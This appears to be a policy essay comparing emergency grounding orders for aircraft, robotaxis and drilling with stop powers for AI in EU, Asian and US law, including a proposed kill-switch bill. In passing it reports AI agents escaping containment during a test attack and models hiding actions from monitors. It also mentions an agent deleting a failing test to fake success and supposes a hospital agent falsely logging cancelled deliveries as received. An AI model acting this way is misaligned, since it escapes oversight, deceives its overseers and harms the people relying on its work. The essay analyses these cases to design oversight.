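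The FAA (2020) later explained that it had been waiting for more detailed tracking data and physical evidence from the Ethiopian flight. It received the tracking data on 11 March, and its analysts studied it until the early hours of 13 March. That day, wreckage showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS. Together with data from the Lion Air flight recorder, this evidence pointed to a possible common cause.

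Some FAA engineers in Seattle did not want to wait and recommended grounding the aircraft because the crashes looked similar, according to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general described by NBC San Diego. On 12 March one of them drafted an estimate that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official took this to mean a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Shepardson reports that the engineer never finished the analysis, and managers never reviewed it, because detailed flight data were missing. Wallace adds that other data suggested the two crashes were unrelated.

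If that 25% risk was spread evenly over the 60 days, the chance of a crash in the two days between the Chinese and American orders was just under 1%. A regulator can defend waiting two days for better data, but the four months after the November directive are harder to justify because the FAA already had its own prediction of more crashes.

### The emergency order and how to challenge it

Federal law lets the head of the FAA issue an immediately effective order after finding an air-safety emergency that requires immediate action. Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell made that finding on 13 March. In the order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), he cited "some similarities" between the accidents and "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA grounded the fleet on that possibility, whereas the Supreme Court had held in the Navy's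 sonar case that a possibility of harm was too little for an injunction.

An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and an individual or small company faced a penalty of up to $13,333 per flight. The FAA could still issue permits to fly an aircraft without passengers to a place where it could be stored, repaired or tested.

Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The court could suspend the order in the meantime, but the law set no deadline for a ruling. Boeing had the most to lose, but according to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing itself recommended the grounding on 13 March to reassure the public. It also expressed "full confidence" in the aircraft.

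Pilots and airlines get a much quicker review when the FAA suspends their own certificates in an emergency. They have 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, whether an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days. With the same right in June 2026, Anthropic could have had a ruling on the Commerce Department's letter within a week.

### What Boeing had to prove

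Elwell's order had no end date. The FAA identified seven problems that Boeing had to fix before the aircraft could fly again. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single faulty reading could set it off. It could push the nose down again five seconds after each correction by the pilots, until they could no longer hold the aircraft level with the control column. The new software uses both sensors, acts only once per event and always leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. The review also found a rare computer fault that could move the tail in a similar way.

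The dates below come mainly from FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

| Date | Step | Days since the US grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the aircraft | 0 |
| Week of 2 December 2019 | Pilots from four airlines test the workload in the cockpit | 264 |
| Week of 29 June 2020 | The FAA and Boeing carry out the certification flights | 474 |
| 21 September 2020 | Public comment on the design changes closes | 558 |
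| 30 September 2020 | The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, flies the aircraft himself | 567 |
| 17 November 2020 | The FAA approves the new design | 615 |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts the grounding order | 616 |
| 20 November 2020 | The FAA publishes the list of compulsory repairs | 618 |

Lifting the order didn't put every aircraft back in the air. According to FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the terms depended on where an aircraft was registered and when it was built:

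- A newly built aircraft needed its own certificate, and FAA staff inspected each one in person.
- A foreign aircraft could enter American airspace, but the FAA could act against it if its home regulator hadn't required the same changes or equally safe ones.
- An existing American aircraft stayed grounded until the FAA published the repair list, as FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) specified, and then until the airline had made the repairs.

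Airlines also had to retrain their pilots. The FAA's staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, but the agency's judgement was in doubt because it had approved the original design. So it brought in experts who had played no part in that approval, and invited nine foreign regulators to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Each country still decided for itself when to let the aircraft return. Europe cleared it in January 2021. Chinese airlines, the first to stop flying it, resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023.

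The FAA lifted the grounding order before Ethiopia had finished investigating its crash. Claude Fable 5 also came back in stages, but Anthropic and officials settled the terms in private, whereas the FAA published its proposed repairs for anyone to comment on.

### Returning the 787 before the cause was known

The FAA had followed the same sequence with another Boeing airliner, the 787. On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and on 16 January a battery failure forced another to make an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the model the same day. Under the directive that Perez quotes, airlines had to modify the battery system by an approved method "before further flight". Boeing added insulation between the battery's cells and put the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft. The FAA approved the design on 19 April, 93 days after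 the grounding, though American investigators didn't publish their findings on the Boston fire until late 2014.

Boeing could prove the aircraft safe without knowing what had started the fires, because the box would contain a fire from any likely cause. OpenAI also relied on containment when it rebuilt its package service, and its agents got past it in less than 47 hours. An AI agent can search for weak points in its containment, which a battery can't do, so a regulator would need stronger proof before accepting containment as a fix for an agent.

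A grounding can also be narrow. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until their operators had inspected them. Most were flying again within about a month.

### Driverless taxis and a recall by software update

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

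The DMV cited safety and Cruise's failure to disclose the full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023). The DMV received the complete video on 13 October, so it could not see everything the taxi had done until half of the 22 days had passed. Cruise said it had shared the material promptly. Air crash investigators collect the flight recorder themselves, but the DMV depended on the company it was investigating, as a regulator would for an AI developer's logs.

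The suspension took effect immediately and had no set length. Under California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test with a safety driver at the wheel, and it received a list of steps for getting its driverless permits back. The DMV had already halved Cruise's permitted fleet of 300 that August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Cruise had five days to appeal, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, but instead stopped its robotaxis across the United States. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits.

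Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 because Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla sent out a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road, as Perez points out.

The update was far cheaper than a grounding, but crashes continued, so in April 2024 federal regulators, who had been investigating since August 2021, opened a new inquiry into whether it worked. Keeping the cars running leaves people on the road with the risk that the repair will fail, whereas grounding a fleet makes the manufacturer and the airlines bear the cost until someone proves that the repair works.

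### The drilling halt that came back after a judge blocked it

The Interior Department's 2010 drilling moratorium shows that a court can block an agency's order when it stops more than the agency can justify. The moratorium began on 28 May, 38 days after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. It halted work on 33 wells and barred new ones in more than 500 feet of water. Companies that served the rigs sued on 7 June, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after it began, which is fast for a case of this size.

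In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" The Interior Department's report had discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet without explaining why the drilling moratorium applied below 500 feet. The report also implied that seven outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, though five of them said they hadn't. Feldman saw no sign that the department had considered suspending only the rigs that failed to meet its new safety rules.

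David Guest, a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, drew the opposite lesson from aviation, arguing that a government could reasonably ground a fleet after one 747 crashed. His comparison works better for aircraft of one model, which share a design, than for 33 wells drilled by different companies with different rigs. The department's best argument was that its resources, already stretched by the spill, couldn't cope with another blowout, whichever rig failed.

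The injunction changed little in practice. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, so companies had little reason to pay to restart their rigs. He issued it on 12 July, 20 days after the ruling. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), it was the same "in scope and substance" but had a fuller explanation. Feldman warned in September that agencies could withdraw and reissue orders to manipulate the courts' jurisdiction (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana). Salazar lifted the second moratorium in October, about seven weeks before it was due to expire.

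Feldman's contempt ruling, which the Fifth Circuit later reversed, led to an award of about $530,000 to the companies. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), by a legal scholar who had also criticised the injunction, called the contempt ruling "beyond the pale". Feldman had blocked the May order only because it was poorly explained. The appeals judges said the case would have been very different if he had found that the department lacked the power to impose a moratorium. An AI company that wins because an agency gave too few reasons could likewise receive a new letter with fuller reasons a few weeks later.

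### Why aircraft are easy to ground, and what a stop costs

An airliner may fly only with official permission. The FAA approves each design with a type certificate, and every aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Governments register aircraft and license airlines, so one short order reaches every aircraft of a model. Investigators have a legal right to the wreckage, and satellites track flights. A parked airliner is harmless, and airlines can often switch its passengers to other aircraft.

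Every copy of an AI model version has the same weights, much as airliners of one type share a design, so an order naming that version would largely avoid the objection that defeated the first drilling moratorium. But nobody keeps a register of copies. OpenAI needed ten days to find every version of its own research models, and nobody could list all the copies of a model with published weights.

The 20-month grounding of the MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71% after the spill and the drilling halt.

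A stop can also kill people if nobody looks after the stopped machine. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes that helped hold the train. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it derailed in the town centre, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada then banned railways from leaving trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main lines. An order to stop an AI agent would similarly need to name someone to cancel the payments and messages the agent had already scheduled.

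## Stop powers in AI laws and bills

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX in an afternoon because federal law gives its head an emergency power over aircraft. Few countries have given any official a similar power over AI. Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company safety policies, and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven.

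| Law | Who can or must stop what | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Officials can have a system or model taken off the market; companies must build in a stop function and suspend risky use | A breach of the act, or a risk to health, safety or rights |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020) | The head of any central agency can have a company activate an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
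| Korea's Framework Act on AI (January 2026) | The science minister can order a company to stop breaking the act | After an investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (March 2026) | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system; officials can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China's generative AI rules (2023) | Providers must stop producing illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | The provider refuses to correct a breach, or the breach is serious |
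| China's rules on human-like AI (July 2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service and keep records; regulators can order them to stop | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a breach |
| California's AI Transparency Act (August 2026) | A developer must cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |

Perez lists thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots separately, though they are much alike. Counting them as one would make the share seven out of 28, or a quarter. Of the seven, only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law target a running system. The other four stop a service, a licence or a flow of content.

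Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies under which they would delay developing or releasing a dangerous model. None of these policies commits the company to building a way to stop a model already in use.

### What EU officials can order now

The EU's broadest power covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article sets no deadline for the Commission to act or for the developer to comply.

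Article 79 covers AI systems, the products that companies build on models. If a national authority finds that a system is risky and breaks the act, it can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of up to 15 working days (three weeks). If the company misses it, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. A recall can include disabling a system that customers are already using.

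The act also requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", a term the act doesn't define.

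Some of these duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the two new dates for high-risk systems, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reprints the general date.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 93, the Commission's power over models, and the fines behind it | 2 August 2026 |
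| Article 79, national orders to correct, withdraw or recall a system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 73, reports within two, ten or 15 days | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 20 and 26, the stop button and companies' duties to correct or suspend high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |

The first three dates make the act look stronger than it is. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so almost nobody has to comply with it today. Article 79 requires a breach as well as a risk, and most of the rules a risky system might break have also been postponed. Developers of the most powerful models do have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice gives them deadlines similar to article 73's.

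The same amendment made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model and of AI features in very large online platforms. These include many of the best-known products. Since 2 December 2026 the act has also banned systems that readily make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards. If Grok's users repeated what they did in January, the AI Office could treat Grok as a banned system, but no national authority could do so under the act. A national authority that spotted the problem first would have to ask the AI Office to act, and could wait up to four months to learn whether it would.

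Before the AI Office finds a company in breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment, but officials can skip this in an emergency. The company can then challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A halt within days therefore seems legally possible, though the act doesn't require anyone to decide that quickly.

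### Emergency shutdown in Korea and suspension in Vietnam

Korea's older act has the simplest trigger. The head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency head doesn't have to investigate first or prove a breach.

However, Korea doesn't require companies to build the shutdown function. The science minister can only recommend it, so an official might send an urgent request to a company that has no way to carry it out. Perez also doubts that a power shared by every agency head would work in an emergency, because no particular office has to prepare for one. Korea's newer AI act doesn't solve this problem, though it provides for research into how to build the function.

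Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act.

Systems that were already running when Vietnam's law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. During that time, officials can suspend a system they determine poses a risk of serious harm, even before any incident occurs. They can suspend a new system only once a serious incident has occurred. It would make more sense to allow suspension based on risk in both cases, since a new system can be just as dangerous as an old one.

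### Reports to California and New York

California and New York require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report, while New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to report it within 24 hours to any law-enforcement or public-safety agency with jurisdiction. A developer could comply by calling a local police force that has never dealt with an AI model. Neither law gives the agency that receives the report any power to stop the model. The agency could pass the information to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court for an order.

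A fast report still has some value because one office might connect reports from different companies, which nobody did for days in July. But the office would need staff who could recognise the connection.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or stop an AI system. It would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

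- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

At $2 an hour per processor, $100 million buys 50 million processor-hours, or 25,000 processors running for about 12 weeks. The revenue condition could exempt the newest models. If it applies to each model separately, Claude Fable 5 would have been exempt throughout 2026, because it came out in June and had no revenue in 2025. The Secretary could close this gap, since the bill requires the department to revise its definitions every year.

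The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
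- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A loss-of-control scenario needn't cause any harm, so a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished arguably qualifies. The jailbreak behind the Commerce Department's June order probably doesn't fit any of the four, because researchers had shown only that Fable 5 might be misused. The BBC reported that Lieu cited that order, in which officials had to use export law "awkwardly", as a reason for his bill. On the published facts, though, the Secretary couldn't have used H.R. 9917 against the model.

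The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had never released. The bill exempts red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, but defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department's lawyers could argue that the exemption no longer covered OpenAI's test once the agents got online. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress could fix this by exempting only tests whose effects stay inside the laboratory.

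Developers would have to keep the ability to take four measures:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering any of them, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records of what the system did, notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on similar records of system activity.

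The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer would have 60 days from the order to go to the D.C. Circuit, which would have no deadline to rule. That court took four weeks to decide Anthropic's request for interim relief. The order would have no end date, and the bill lists no conditions for lifting it.

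After a hearing, a developer that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That would deter the smallest companies the bill covers, whose systems might earn about $1.4 million a day. A model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in $27 million a day, so its owner could pay the maximum and still have money left over. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose shutdown function failed on the day of an order might owe nothing.

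Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, after which he would have to introduce it again. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The bill's chances may improve in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu chair of their caucus.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including incident reporting, which could weaken laws like California's and New York's. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to preserve state laws that give more protection, but she hadn't published the new text by the end of the month.

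### Voluntary commitments in Washington

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed a week before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing new models. Under the scheme, developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order divides security work among five officials without naming a leader. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though prosecution would come only after the damage.

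Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. It recommends that companies check themselves through four layers: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no commitment to halt a model.

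Neither document would let an official stop a running system. Early access could still make some stops unnecessary, because officials who found a danger could ask for a delay before release, as they did with GPT-5.6.

### Processors that stop unless someone renews their licence

An order to stop depends on someone noticing a problem, deciding to act and reaching the machines. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a different arrangement in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which Perez discusses. They would put a security module on each AI processor and link the processor's operation to a licence key that expires. In outline, it would work like this:

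1. The manufacturer builds the module into the processor, with a way of recognising genuine licences.
2. The owner applies for a licence to the manufacturer or a regulator.
3. The licence issuer sends a digitally signed key that lasts for a set period.
4. The processor checks the signature and runs until the key expires. Without a new one, it stops or slows down.

This reverses the usual default, under which a system runs until someone halts it. The change matters most for machines officials can't find or reach, such as a thief's hidden server running stolen weights.

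The length of a licence determines how quickly an official can halt a system by refusing to renew it. With a 30-day licence, the wait would average 15 days and could reach 30. A one-day licence would cut the average to 12 hours, but the owner would then need a renewal every day, and if the licensing office's computers failed for a day, every company it licensed could lose a day's computing.

The default would also change what a developer has to ask a court for. A developer that receives an order to stop can ask a judge to suspend it. A developer whose licence has expired would need the judge to make the regulator issue a new one, which is harder to win, as it was for Parler once its service was down. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency is considering a timely renewal application. That rule would protect an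 honest company from a slow regulator, but it would also let a dangerous system keep running until the regulator decided, so Congress would probably have to write an exception.

The technology isn't ready either. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate controls built into processors as low in readiness, a rating they give to ideas without working prototypes. Processors already sold wouldn't have these controls. Barnett and colleagues find no technical obstacle to tracking shipments of new processors, inspecting data centres or restricting what happens inside them. Those measures would reach large developers sooner than built-in controls, but would miss a small group with one server.

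### Objections to a stop power

A government could use any of these powers against a company it dislikes. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so this isn't a remote possibility. H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to identify an incident and report to Congress, which is more than Lutnick had to do in June. But the loss-of-control trigger is so broad that an official looking for an excuse could probably find one in any large model's records. In September, the court that would review the order deferred heavily to the Pentagon on national security.

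Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must give it proper standards and a defined process. He notes that days before the June letter, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models. Amodei wanted officials to rely on a third-party assessment and wanted protection against "political favoritism". H.R. 9917 wouldn't require the Secretary to get an outside assessment.

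Perez proposes orders that state their reasons, name the conditions for a return to service and expire after a short time unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. The Supreme Court has held the SEC to a similar limit on trading suspensions. Under Perez's proposal, the agency could keep a dangerous model out of service by renewing the order on new evidence.

An order made in good faith can also be wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that depend on a model. H.R. 9917 would require the department to consider critical infrastructure, backup systems and earlier versions of a model when it writes its regulations. The department wouldn't have to consider them again before each order, except as part of the general requirement to be proportionate. The bill would not provide compensation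 for a mistaken halt.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be able to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients or authorise payments. That would cost money and require staff who still knew how to do the work. But the preparation would also help a hospital during ordinary outages, even if no official ever ordered a halt.

Officials also depend on companies to tell them what went wrong. Under the EU act, a business using a high-risk system must suspend it if it sees a risk, but it relies on the provider's instructions to know what to look for. H.R. 9917 would give a developer 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents on the 20th, so a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The Secretary could subpoena documents and open an investigation without a report,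 but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

Employees and outsiders can supply some of the missing information. California and Connecticut forbid developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. In September Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only by contract, so the evaluators have no legal right to stay if a company withdraws.

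Many systems would be beyond the reach of these laws. H.R. 9917 excludes models that developers use only internally, and a developer can't switch off copies of a model once it has published the weights. Perez finds no law in force that lets officials order a halt at the servers, processors or power supply on which an agent runs. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut them down. The bill would also have covered model training, which H.R. 9917 doesn't mention.

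Voluntary cooperation between companies has worked before, but it is fragile. When the Conficker worm spread from late 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez therefore proposes a power to order cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways that carry agents' requests to stop a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. The host would still have to separate the dangerous agent from other customers' work.

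### One incident, 72 hours, three sets of rules

Suppose an American developer sells an agent, built on its own model, that orders blood and medicines for 300 hospitals in Europe and the United States. In February 2027 the developer tells the agent to reduce waste. The agent begins cancelling ten deliveries an hour and recording them as received. Assume that the model is large enough to fall under all three sets of rules, and that in the last column H.R. 9917 and its regulations are already in force.

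| Hour | Event | EU rules | Current US law | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts cancelling deliveries | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
| 9 | A hospital in Lyon finds its blood stocks low and tells the developer | The hospital can stop using the agent and complain to the AI Office | American hospitals can stop using it, but haven't heard | No order yet, because officials haven't heard |
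| 12 | The developer finds cancellations at 40 hospitals, but leaves the agent running while it writes a fix | A report to the AI Office could be due in two days | Reports could be due in California and New York in 24 hours | A report is due in 15 days |
| 14 | A hospital in Ohio runs out of blood and calls Homeland Security | The Commission can require the developer to withdraw the model | Homeland Security can only ask for a halt; a state attorney general can go to court | The Secretary can order a halt after consulting two officials |
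| 20 | | The AI Office can still demand data and access | A judge may be reading the state's request | The Secretary orders the agent suspended, and it stops at hour 22 |
| 36 | | | The state reports are due | |
| 60 | | The two-day report is due | | |
| 68 | | | | The developer's time to petition the Secretary runs out |
| 72 | The developer's fix is ready | The developer can restart the agent unless officials have acted | The developer can restart the agent unless a judge has acted | The agent stays off until the Secretary lifts the order |

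The agent would cancel 720 deliveries in 72 hours if nobody intervened, 220 with the Secretary's order, and 120 if the developer switched it off immediately after finding the problem. Even the quickest government order in the example therefore prevents fewer cancellations than a cautious developer would. The order also depends on the Ohio hospital's call, since the developer's report might not have arrived until hour 372.

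Under EU rules, the developer could challenge a withdrawal before the Court of Justice, but the withdrawal would stay in force unless the court suspended it. In the United States, the developer could ask a judge to dissolve a temporary restraining order on two days' notice. The Commerce Department could send another export-control letter, but that would restrict only foreign access. Because this developer knows which hospitals are American, it could cut off the hospital in Lyon and leave the agent running in Ohio.

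H.R. 9917 would let the developer, but not the hospitals, appeal to the Secretary and then to the D.C. Circuit. The other 260 hospitals would lose an ordering system that had worked properly for them. The Secretary could avoid this with an order that disabled only the agent's ability to cancel deliveries, if the department understood the system well enough by hour 20 to write one.

The developer would also have to petition by hour 68, four hours before its fix would be ready. After that it could still ask the Secretary to lift the order, but the Secretary would have no deadline to answer.
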